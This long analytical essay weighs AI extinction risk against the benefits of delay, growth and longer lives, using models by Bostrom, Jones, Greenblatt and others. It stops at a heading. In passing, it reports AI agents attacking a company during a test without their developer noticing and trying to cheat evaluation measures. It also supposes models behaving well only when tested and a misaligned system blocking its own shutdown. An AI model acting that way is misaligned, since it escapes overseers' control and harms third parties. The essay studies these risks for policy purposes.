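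Reaching 95% with Carlsmith's method would require an average probability of more than 99% per step. Yudkowsky would reject the method, and his best reason is that the steps have a common cause. If nobody can choose the goals of a trained system, every sufficiently capable system is likely to have the wrong ones. Containing one would only postpone the problem until somebody built the next. His and Soares's claim is about superintelligence, so they could accept that weaker AI is fairly safe. When Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report, his estimate was more than 77% by 2070.

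Their argument depends heavily on alignment methods continuing to fail. If training against visible power-seeking worked well even on very capable systems, most of the argument would no longer hold. They would answer that humanity gets only one attempt with a system strong enough to kill everyone, so success with weaker systems proves little.

People at the other extreme can argue that AI may never need goals of its own. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that there will be no strong incentive to build APS systems, because collections of specialised tools might do the same work. Companies also lose money when their products disobey customers, and most failures would start small enough to fix. People have held back from dangerous or disturbing technologies before. Nobody clones humans, and Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more use of nuclear weapons than there has been.

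These are good reasons to doubt that disaster is the default, but they are far too weak to support an estimate of 0.01%. That figure would require an average probability of about 22% at each of the six steps, or near-certainty that one particular step won't happen. It is hard to justify that much certainty about systems that don't exist yet, especially after hundreds of agents attacked a company without their developer noticing.

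The extreme estimates also differ in how much else someone needs to know before choosing a launch date. A risk of 0.01% is one hundredth of the lowest break-even risk in the earlier table, so there is no reason to wait under the table's assumptions. At 95%, waiting loses little because the launch would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting would be worthwhile even if safety work removed only one ten-thousandth of the remaining AI risk each year.

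## How much extra time would make AI safer

Even a very high transition risk is a reason to delay only if delay lowers it. If λ, the rate of safety progress, is zero, a launch with a 90% chance of disaster today would have the same chance in ten years, and waiting would only add other dangers.

Nobody has measured λ, and most published values are guesses. For anyone who counts only humanity's survival, even a very low value justifies some delay. Waiting is worthwhile while λ is above h(1−r)/r. If the risk, r, is 20% and the loss from a year's delay, h, is 0.1%, safety work has to remove only 0.4% of the remaining risk each year. The value of λ matters much more for judging how long to wait and whether the benefit of a delay outweighs the harm a badly run pause could do.

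### Risk that time does not remove

Research may be unable to shrink part of r, although the formula treats all of it as reducible. A government that wants to use AI to take power permanently will probably still want to after ten more years of alignment research, and better alignment might even help it by making the AI more obedient.

Suppose that research can't reduce 15 points of a 20% risk, and that the other 5 points fall by 10% a year. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best delay drops from 30 years to about 18. That delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to only about 83%, compared with 96% if research could reduce the whole risk.

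Extra time can also help with the political part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that society has more time to prepare if advanced AI arrives later. His concerns include governments having no time to make policy and power concentrating in a few companies and countries. Legislatures and courts would have to use the extra years to address these problems, and a laboratory's progress on alignment is no evidence that they will.

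### An early guess

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) models risk as falling from 50% by one percentage point a year. It lists three things that could change this rate. Researchers solve the easier problems first, which slows progress. Growth in the number of researchers speeds it up, though they may get in each other's way. The work also becomes more relevant as advanced AI gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. The paper assumes that these effects roughly cancel out, so the rate stays constant.

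It treats an answer within a factor of ten as good enough. That is precise enough for deciding whether to wait at all, but not for deciding how long. With a background risk of 0.1%, its first-year pace (a λ of 2%) gave a best delay of about 118 years in Binder's model. The best delay falls to 23 years if λ is ten times higher and rises to about 200 years if it is ten times lower.

### Before and after the real system exists

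Bostrom replaces the constant rate of safety progress with one that varies by phase. Before anyone has a system that can do most human work, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and they don't know which design will succeed. He expects moderate progress in this period and uses rates of 5% or 10% a year. Once the system exists, researchers can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, adjust it directly, and use it to help with the research. He expects very fast progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then several years at roughly the original moderate pace, and after that very slow progress on fundamental problems.

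The table applies one of his sets of rates to a system that carries a 20% risk on the day it is ready.

| Time since the system was ready | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| The following year | 25% | 10.5% |
| The next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| The next 10 years | 2% | 6.6% |

The first 16 months of a pause remove more risk than the next 15 years. If each year of waiting causes a loss of 0.1%, the best wait under the break-even formula is still 33 years, which raises the chance of survival by about 12 percentage points. A 16-month pause provides 9.4 of those points, so it is better than a 33-year pause if the longer one is even three or four percentage points more likely to become permanent.

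The same rates explain why Bostrom prefers a late pause to an early one. A one-year pause before the system exists lowers a 20% risk to 19%. A one-year pause that starts on the day the system is ready lowers the same risk to 11.4%. An early pause would have to last 11 years to lower it that much.

Bostrom goes further and finds that it is often best to hurry through the early phase to reach the productive one. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 20% and progress in the meantime is 5% a year. The best plan is to build the system at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months. But this result depends on counting only the interests of people now alive, many of whom would die during those five years. For humanity's survival alone, the five years are worth having, because they lower the risk at launch from 10.5% to 8.1% and add about half a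 percentage point of background risk. So the phases are a reason to pause late rather than early, but they aren't by themselves a reason to race now.

Extra time also gives developers a chance to find out how dangerous a system is. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the average launch in one scenario comes a year and a half later, and the average risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, good results allow a launch two years sooner at a slightly higher risk. The tests are useful only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on the results.

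Relying on a late pause has two problems. Developers have to recognise when to begin it, and the system they want to study may already be dangerous inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, long before anything the company would have called a launch. Bostrom himself expects that any change in the general level of danger around this time will probably be for the worse.

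### What evidence would bear on these rates

Bostrom chose his rates to illustrate a pattern, and the pattern is plausible. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares studying alignment on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, λ was close to zero three years ago and is much higher now.

Researchers should be able to test that to some extent by running the same tests on one model before and after several months of safety work, to see how fast bad behaviour becomes rarer. It would be harder, but more important, to test whether a fix that works on one generation of models still works on the next. If fixes keep failing as models become more capable, progress on today's models is weak evidence about the risk from the system that matters. Falling failure rates could also overstate λ if capable models behave well only in tests.

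λ measures how much safer a system of given ability becomes with another year's work. It can be high even while the danger from each new model grows, so trends in that danger are a poor guide to it. For example, The Indian Express reported that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models seriously misbehave from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. That doesn't show that safety work is failing, because the models also became more powerful.

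### Estimates that depend on lead time

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has given unusually explicit estimates of how risk varies with time and effort. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimates the chance of an AI takeover under four levels of political will.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety | Takeover risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments reach a strong international agreement to slow down | About 10 years | 7% |
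| B | The US government makes a longer lead a top security priority | 1–3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends much of its lead on safety | 2–9 months | 20% |
| D | Only 10–30 people at the leading company take the danger seriously | Little or none | 45% |

These figures imply a value for λ. The middles of Plan C's and Plan B's ranges are about a year and a half apart, and the risk falls by 24% a year between them. Plans B and A are about eight years apart, and the risk falls by only 7% a year between them. This is close to Bostrom's pattern of fast progress followed by slow progress, and the figures come from someone who was not using his model.

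But the plans differ in much more than time. A world that could agree to Plan A would probably also have better security, more safety researchers and less pressure to cut corners, so part of the fall from 13% to 7% is not due to the extra time. The largest drop, from 45% to 20% at the bottom of the table, comes with only a few months of extra time, so most of it must come from having a company that wants to use those months well. If that is right, an extra year forced on a company that doesn't take the danger seriously would be worth much less than an extra year for one that does.

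### "An extra year or two" or many years

Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He gave no figures. If "greatly" means by half, his claim implies that safety work would remove 50% of the remaining risk in one year, or 29% per year over two years. Both rates are at least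 fourteen times the rate in the 2022 analysis.

In his November essay, Amodei added that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making them that small would take many years of slower development. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research.

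Lifland and Amodei may disagree less about λ than it seems. In 2022 Lifland's estimates implied a risk of about 44% if transformative AI arrived. If safety work halved that risk every 18 months, which is about what Amodei's words suggest, it would still take about eight years to reach 1%. So Lifland could accept Amodei's rate and still ask for most of a decade. They would then disagree about how high the risk is now and how low it has to go.

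Kokotajlo also wants a slowdown of about a decade. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, and that the present course doesn't allow enough. He thinks the economy might double every year even during the slowdown. Growth that fast would leave little risk of stagnation, although he is forecasting an economy unlike any that has existed.

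The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects Amodei's optimism more fundamentally. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. They disagree about whether the same kind of work will succeed on much more capable systems, and a year of good results on current models wouldn't settle that.

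### Making safety research faster instead

If AI could do safety research, a year's work might take a month, and a delay would be unnecessary. Bostrom's fast phases already assume some help of this kind. But AI also speeds up the development of dangerous abilities, so the need for a delay depends on which kind of research it speeds up more.

Suppose dangerous systems are two years away at today's pace. If AI doubles the speed of all research, they arrive in one year, and safety researchers have done as much work as they would have in two. If AI makes capability research four times faster and safety research only twice as fast, dangerous systems arrive after six months, with half as much safety work done. Faster safety research can therefore substitute for a delay only if AI speeds up safety research more than capability research.

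AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Much capability research has a clear measure of success, such as whether a program runs or an answer is correct. Alignment research often has none, because nobody knows what a correct solution for a superintelligence would look like. When researchers do invent a measure, AI agents may learn to cheat it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do.

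Some parts of safety research are well specified, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, and AI could speed those up a great deal. Developers can also choose to use AI more for safety research than for capability research. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it, but it may use the model for alignment and security work from the first day. A longer period of this kind would delay capability research while speeding up safety work, though it would depend on the company distinguishing honestly between the two.

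According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. Having better researchers might raise λ, but the plan would require a delay of decades before the first of them could start work.

### What the pauses of 2026 bought

OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it added guardrails. The work was mostly on containing agents that had already caused trouble. That is valuable, but it is not the deep study of alignment that advocates of a long pause have in mind.

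Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports that the company wanted the time to strengthen its security and improve alignment, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Better security against theft makes it less likely that a careless developer ends up with a copy of the model, though it doesn't make the model better aligned.

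A six-week pause delays dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland's group has modelled how long several measures would delay it. The table lists these estimates and adds how each delay would change a 20% risk at two rates of safety progress.

| Measure | Resulting delay | Fall in risk at 5% a year | Fall in risk at 25% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
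| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | under 0.01 points | 0.04 points |
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 4 weeks | 0.08 points | 0.4 points |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | 3.5–5 months | 0.3–0.4 points | 1.6–2.3 points |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 1–2 years | 1–2 points | 5–9 points |

The figures for the waiting periods are median delays to AI that could do nearly all white-collar work, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The last two columns count only the extra time, not the direct benefit of better security. Still, Anthropic's voluntary steps add far less than the year or two that Amodei asked for, and even the law he proposes, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, adds less than half a year.

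*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the 14-day wait is absurdly short. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. The modelled delay is even shorter, presumably because developers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

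Another complaint is that outsiders can't check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company alone decides when the work is finished. The complaint is fair for the public, but Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who could confirm the dates and what the staff did with the time. If the evaluators also published test results from before and after a pause of this kind, it would provide some of the missing evidence about λ.

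### How a pause can fail

The lower λ is, the smaller the side effects that would make a pause harmful. If the risk starts at 20% and each year of delay lowers the chance of survival by 0.1%, a two-year pause raises that chance by 1.8 percentage points when safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and by 8.6 points when it removes 25%. At the 5% rate, a side effect that added two points to the risk would make the pause harmful. Bostrom lists more than a dozen possible side effects.

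A pause could lead to a build-up of unused computing power. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training larger models is banned, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in ability, with no chance for society to get used to the systems in between. The usual reply is to limit the inputs to AI research too. Lifland favours caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and Kokotajlo has suggested that companies could be required to use 80% of theirs to serve customers. Such caps slow the improvement of algorithms but not the production of chips, so governments would also have to lift them gradually. The problem is much smaller for a one-year pause than for a twenty-year one. After long enough, as Bostrom warns, people might be able to run dangerous models on ordinary home computers, and no government could then control how the pause ended.

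Less careful developers could also catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Kokotajlo replies, in an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. That is a good answer while Chinese companies are behind and copying, but a rival that has caught up can continue alone. Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead with export controls on chips and better protection against theft. But a lead of 6 to 12 months is too short to allow an extra year or two unless China slows down as well, which is why Lifland puts so much weight on an international agreement.

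Many researchers argue that safety work needs frontier models, so halting development would also halt progress on safety. Bostrom's phases partly support this, since the most valuable research begins only when the real system exists. But if researchers can learn as much from current models as Amodei believes, they won't run out of things to learn from them in a few months. The objection therefore counts against a long freeze at one level of ability, but not against repeated short pauses.

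Several short pauses could reduce risk more than a single pause of the same total length. If every new generation of models brought a burst of fast safety progress, five pauses of 3.6 months at Bostrom's top rate would reduce a 20% risk to 3.3%, compared with 10.3% for a single 18-month pause at the end. The 3.3% figure depends on the optimistic assumption that each generation reveals new problems relevant to the final one and that all the earlier fixes keep working. If fixes for one generation fail on the next, the time spent on the early pauses is largely wasted.

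Governments might also design a pause badly. Companies could end up filling in forms that do nothing about the danger, or an exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories with less oversight. Simple rules are safer because an evaluator can check whether a company waited 60 days or stayed under a limit on computing power, whereas nobody yet knows how to settle arguments about whether a model is "safe enough". Lifland accepts that governments can't avoid such arguments entirely if they can block dangerous models, but he would still give them that power because he trusts companies less. The exemption for military work is harder to deal with, since governments would be checking themselves.

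A pause that comes too early, or a call for one that everyone ignores, could make people less willing to listen later. In 2023 Musk and many others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The laboratories carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Amodei and Altman had not signed, yet three years later both called for a slower pace. The failure of the letter did not stop them from changing their minds when the evidence changed, although it may have made other people more sceptical.

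Finally, a pause might never end. This danger is greater with a treaty than with a voluntary pause, which commercial pressure would probably end within weeks, judging by the pauses of 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt with no end date, to last until people can build superintelligence safely. If safety progress slows to 2% a year after the first six years, as in the table of Bostrom's phases, cutting the risk from 8.1% to 1% would take roughly another century. A fixed expiry date would prevent an endless pause, but the treaty would then expire even if researchers had learned nothing.

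## What faster growth and longer lives are worth against extinction risk

The break-even formula counts only humanity's chance of survival. It leaves out other benefits of AI, such as curing cancer or making everyone rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023, published in a journal in 2024) adds these benefits and asks how much extinction risk they could justify. He doesn't claim to settle whether to stop AI, because the answer depends on numbers nobody knows, but he uses his model to show which of them matter most.

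### A rule for when to stop

In Jones's model, society chooses how many years to run AI. While AI is running, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability k that AI kills everyone. Both the growth and the danger stop when society switches AI off. Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. For k he tries 1% and 2%, and says he made both figures up.

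After T years, consumption has risen from c<sub>0</sub> to c = c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>, and the probability that humanity is still alive is e<sup>−kT</sup>. Let u(c) be the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of life with consumption c, and let death count as zero. The best T is the one that maximises

e<sup>−kT</sup> × u(c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>).

Running AI for another year puts all of u(c) at risk with probability k, so the expected loss is k × u(c). The same year raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to wellbeing, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, which means when

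u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/k.

The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It is worth continuing to run AI while that value is below g/k. Population size and the discount rate do not affect this condition because they multiply the loss and the gain equally.

American regulators value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that Jones uses for average consumption. If AI's yearly extinction risk is 1%, g/k is 10, which is more than six, so society should switch AI on. If the risk is 2%, g/k is 5, which is already less than six, so society should never run AI. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

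A year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so a society that starts running AI eventually reaches the stopping point. How soon depends on γ (the coefficient of risk aversion), which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones gets these results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
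| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's value of 1.5, the rule gives about eight years of use and an 8% chance of extinction.

### Why the value of extra consumption matters so much

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Going from $40,000 a year to $80,000 is worth as much as going from $40 million to $80 million. However rich people become, the prospect of another doubling can therefore still justify some risk of extinction.

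With γ at 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much to the value of a year of life as the doubling before. If today's consumption is 1, a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and it never reaches 7. A person who risks their life for the wealth AI could bring therefore risks losing 6 per year of life to gain at most 1. With γ at 3, the most they can gain is 0.5.

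Under logarithmic utility, if the yearly risk fell from 1% to 0.5%, it would be optimal for society to run AI for 140 years, until consumption had risen more than a million-fold. The total chance of extinction would rise from 33% to 50%, because people would use the safer AI for so much longer. Few people would accept that trade-off, which is a good reason to prefer a higher γ.

But a fixed ceiling on wellbeing may be wrong too. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a commentary on Jones's paper, Tom Houlden (2024) relays Trammell's objection that even unlimited money can't buy a medicine nobody has invented, so new products may keep raising the ceiling. If they do, growth from AI is worth more than Jones's figures for a γ of 2 or 3 imply.

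People at different incomes should also disagree about the gamble. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% to start running AI. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption and would refuse any risk above about 0.8%. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones's worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Their wealth should make them cautious, but a low γ could easily outweigh that effect.

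The simple model treats AI's danger as a state risk that ends when people switch AI off, and it assumes they keep the wealth afterwards. But a misaligned system might prevent people from switching it off after 4.5 years, and voters used to 10% growth might not want to stop. If developing advanced AI is a one-time gamble, society can't limit the danger by using it briefly.

### Trading lives for lives

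In Jones's second model, the extinction risk occurs only once, like the transition risk in the break-even formula. Society either adopts AI, with an immediate chance of extinction, or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Jones discounts the future at an effective 1% a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

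| What AI brings if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

The second row shows the value of a "singularity", a burst of progress so fast that consumption becomes infinite. When γ is 2, a singularity justifies only about two percentage points more risk than 10% growth does. SIEPR quotes Jones saying that 10% growth would be just as good, since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

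Longer lives have a much larger effect because they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With a death rate of 1% and a discount rate of 1%, the value of future life shrinks by 2% a year, so all future years together are worth 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, the value shrinks by 1.5% a year and the total rises to about 67 years. A gamble on 67 years is better than a certain 50 as long as the chance of losing everything is below 25%. Extra consumption accounts for the few remaining percentage points in the table.

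Jones reasons that a person can die of cancer or because of AI, and only the total risk of death matters. Bostrom's model of life-years for people now alive starts from the same tradeoff, treating a certain loss of 10% of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk. The weight given to distant years can also raise or lower the cutoffs substantially.

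The health gains need closer scrutiny than the growth rate because they account for most of the cutoff. In the model, the death rate halves on the day AI arrives. If halving took 20 years, with γ at 2, the cutoff would drop from 29% to about 23%. That is still high, so slow clinical trials don't defeat the argument.

A more serious problem is that Jones assumes a world without AI would grow 2% richer every year forever but never lower its death rate. If ordinary medicine could achieve half of AI's reduction, bringing the death rate to 0.75%, the cutoff would fall from 29% to about 18%. The 29% figure therefore already assumes that medicine stagnates without AI, and raising it for that reason would count the stagnation twice.

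### What stagnation adds

Stagnation matters in these models because it makes the alternative to AI worse. Jones's simple model is the extreme case because growth stops completely when AI is switched off. The one-in-three gamble is optimal under logarithmic utility for people who would otherwise get no growth.

Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever AI is off. With γ at 1.01, very close to logarithmic utility, this cuts the best length of time to use AI from 37 years to 15, and the total chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. Both fall because AI now adds eight percentage points of growth a year instead of ten, and because extinction would destroy a future that would have grown richer even without AI.

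Counting the growth that would happen without AI can reverse the decision when γ is higher. Suppose γ is 2, AI's yearly risk is 1%, and society discounts the future by 2% a year. The first year of AI use puts 1% of the future's value at risk. If growth would otherwise stop, the extra consumption adds about 1.7%, so running AI for a few years is worthwhile. If growth of 2% would continue without AI, the extra consumption adds only about 0.6%, and society should never switch AI on. Houlden calls the effect of ordinary growth modest in most of the cases he tried, partly because some of them assume that AI brings 30% growth, which is much larger than 2%.

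Jones's second model gives a similar result for a one-time risk. The table uses his formula and assumes that AI brings 10% growth and doesn't change death rates. Only what happens without AI varies.

| Growth without AI | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% a year forever | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 2% for 50 years, then none | 38% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| None from today | 44% | 12% | 7% |

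Immediate stagnation more than doubles the acceptable risk when γ is 2. But falling birth rates can't stop growth immediately, and stagnation that is certain to begin in 50 years raises the acceptable risk by only one percentage point. If the chance of stagnation is 52%, as MacAskill's 2022 figures imply for a world without advanced AI, the increase is only about half a point.

Preventing stagnation can justify more extinction risk than speeding up growth. Suppose growth would otherwise stop today, and AI only keeps it at 2%, the pessimistic possibility that Jones raised in 2025. With γ at 2, that AI would justify a 7.7% risk. An AI that raised growth from 2% to 10% would justify only 4.9%, because the first two points of growth do more for people than the next eight. This is the strongest stagnation argument for AI, but it depends on growth stopping soon. It also favours using limited AI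 tools to keep growth going, if they carry less risk than systems able to replace most intellectual workers.

### Waiting for a safer system

All these cutoffs come from comparing adopting AI with never having it, so they don't imply that society should launch as soon as the risk falls below them. Jones points out that it may be better to wait until the risk can't fall any further, and to apply his calculation then.

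If γ is 2 and AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, the cutoff is 29%. But if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 5%, which takes about 14 years from a starting risk of 20%. The 29% cutoff is much higher because it applies when the alternative is to lose AI's benefits forever, whereas another year of waiting loses only one year of them. If AI doesn't reduce death rates, it is best to wait about 31 years, until the risk is just under 1%. These figures leave out background risk and the chance that a delay becomes permanent, both of which would shorten the wait.

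Houlden adds pauses to Jones's simple model. He first tests a six-month pause when AI would bring 30% growth at a yearly extinction risk of 1%. The pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9% a year. Depending on the assumptions, it changes the value of the future by anywhere from a 3.27% gain to a loss of around 0.4%. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the pause achieves the larger risk reduction or the discount rate is low.

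He then lets society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The best pause lasts 5 years in one case, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, cutting it to 0.27%. He originally found that pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved fairly quickly and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption lost its value slowly. In August 2025, however, he reported an error in his code. It had selected pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones without checking whether a very different length was better still. With the code corrected, pausing is also best under some other settings, so the original finding is not good evidence against it.

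A high γ makes the growth that a pause postpones less valuable, so it would be odd if it also made pauses pointless. Houlden's result probably arises because people with a high γ would run AI for only a few years, so they would face little total danger and gain little from making each year safer. That reasoning doesn't apply to a one-time launch risk, which people face in full however briefly they use the system.

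### Paying for safety

Society could also spend more on reducing the risk, whatever the launch date. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts by noting that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5% of output a year, provided the money removes the risk.

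Jones therefore models how much spending reduces the risk. In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and at most half of that risk is removable. Spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. He finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. A four-year delay would achieve the same reduction if safety work removed 10% of the risk each year.

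He also ran the model ten million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output a year. In about a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. None of these estimates counts future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on catastrophic risks.

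But Jones's main example fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending a year's output costs about $85,000 per person and lowers each person's chance of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The first dollars spent reduce risk somewhat more than the average dollar, but the benefit is still less than the cost. The model appears to reach 15.8% because it compares one year of lost consumption with safety gains that take ten years of spending.

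Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. On that basis, the 15.8% figure corresponds to a starting risk of 10%, and a risk of 5% justifies spending about 8% of output a year. With a risk of 1%, the best policy in the main example is to spend nothing. If the danger falls within a decade, the 5% or 10% medians from the surveys of AI researchers still justify heavy spending. A 1% risk justifies it only if money reduces the risk more effectively than Jones assumes.

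That effectiveness is as uncertain as the rate of safety progress, because nobody has measured either. It could easily be much higher for the first few billion dollars than for the last trillion, because the first few billion could pay for obvious work that nobody has done yet. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right amount is, only that it is far more than anyone spends now. He suggested at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion straightforward to justify. A sum that size could be worthwhile even if the larger ones are not.

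Money can't completely replace time in safety research. If the most useful research begins only when the real system exists, as Bostrom expects, even a laboratory with unlimited funds would need a pause to do it. Jones's slides list slowing down while investing in safety research as one possible way to reduce the risk, and focusing on narrow AI for purposes such as medical research as another.

Competing companies have little reason to slow down or fund safety research on their own, so Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips they use to train and run AI, and spending the revenue on safety research. A tax high enough to raise hundreds of billions of dollars would also slow AI development by making computing more expensive.

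## Counting only people now alive

Nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century, whether or not AI destroys humanity. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone decides. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill eight billion people early, but the loss of all later generations would add nothing to the harm. People who hold this view reason that someone who is never conceived can't be deprived of anything.

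Bostrom takes this view to work out when to launch superintelligence. He thinks a launch is more like risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette, which some critics of AI compare it to.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In his simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, better medicine holds everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once.

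If the risk of failure is r, launching gives people (1 − r) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 years as long as r is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version uses four quantities. The yearly death rate is m<sub>0</sub> without superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q<sub>0</sub> without it and q<sub>1</sub> after it. A constant death rate of m gives an average remaining life of 1/m years, so never launching is worth q<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub> and launching now is worth (1 − r) × q<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>. Launching is better when

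r < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub>m<sub>0</sub>).

If AI adds only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the threshold falls from 97% to 33%. If AI also makes each year of life twice as good, the threshold rises to 67%, and if it makes each year ten times as good, to 93%.

Bostrom told a critic that it would be misleading to read 97% as an acceptable risk, because the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk. The model leaves out, among other things, how the years are distributed and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the tenth. Bostrom also said that he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily.

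### The best time to launch

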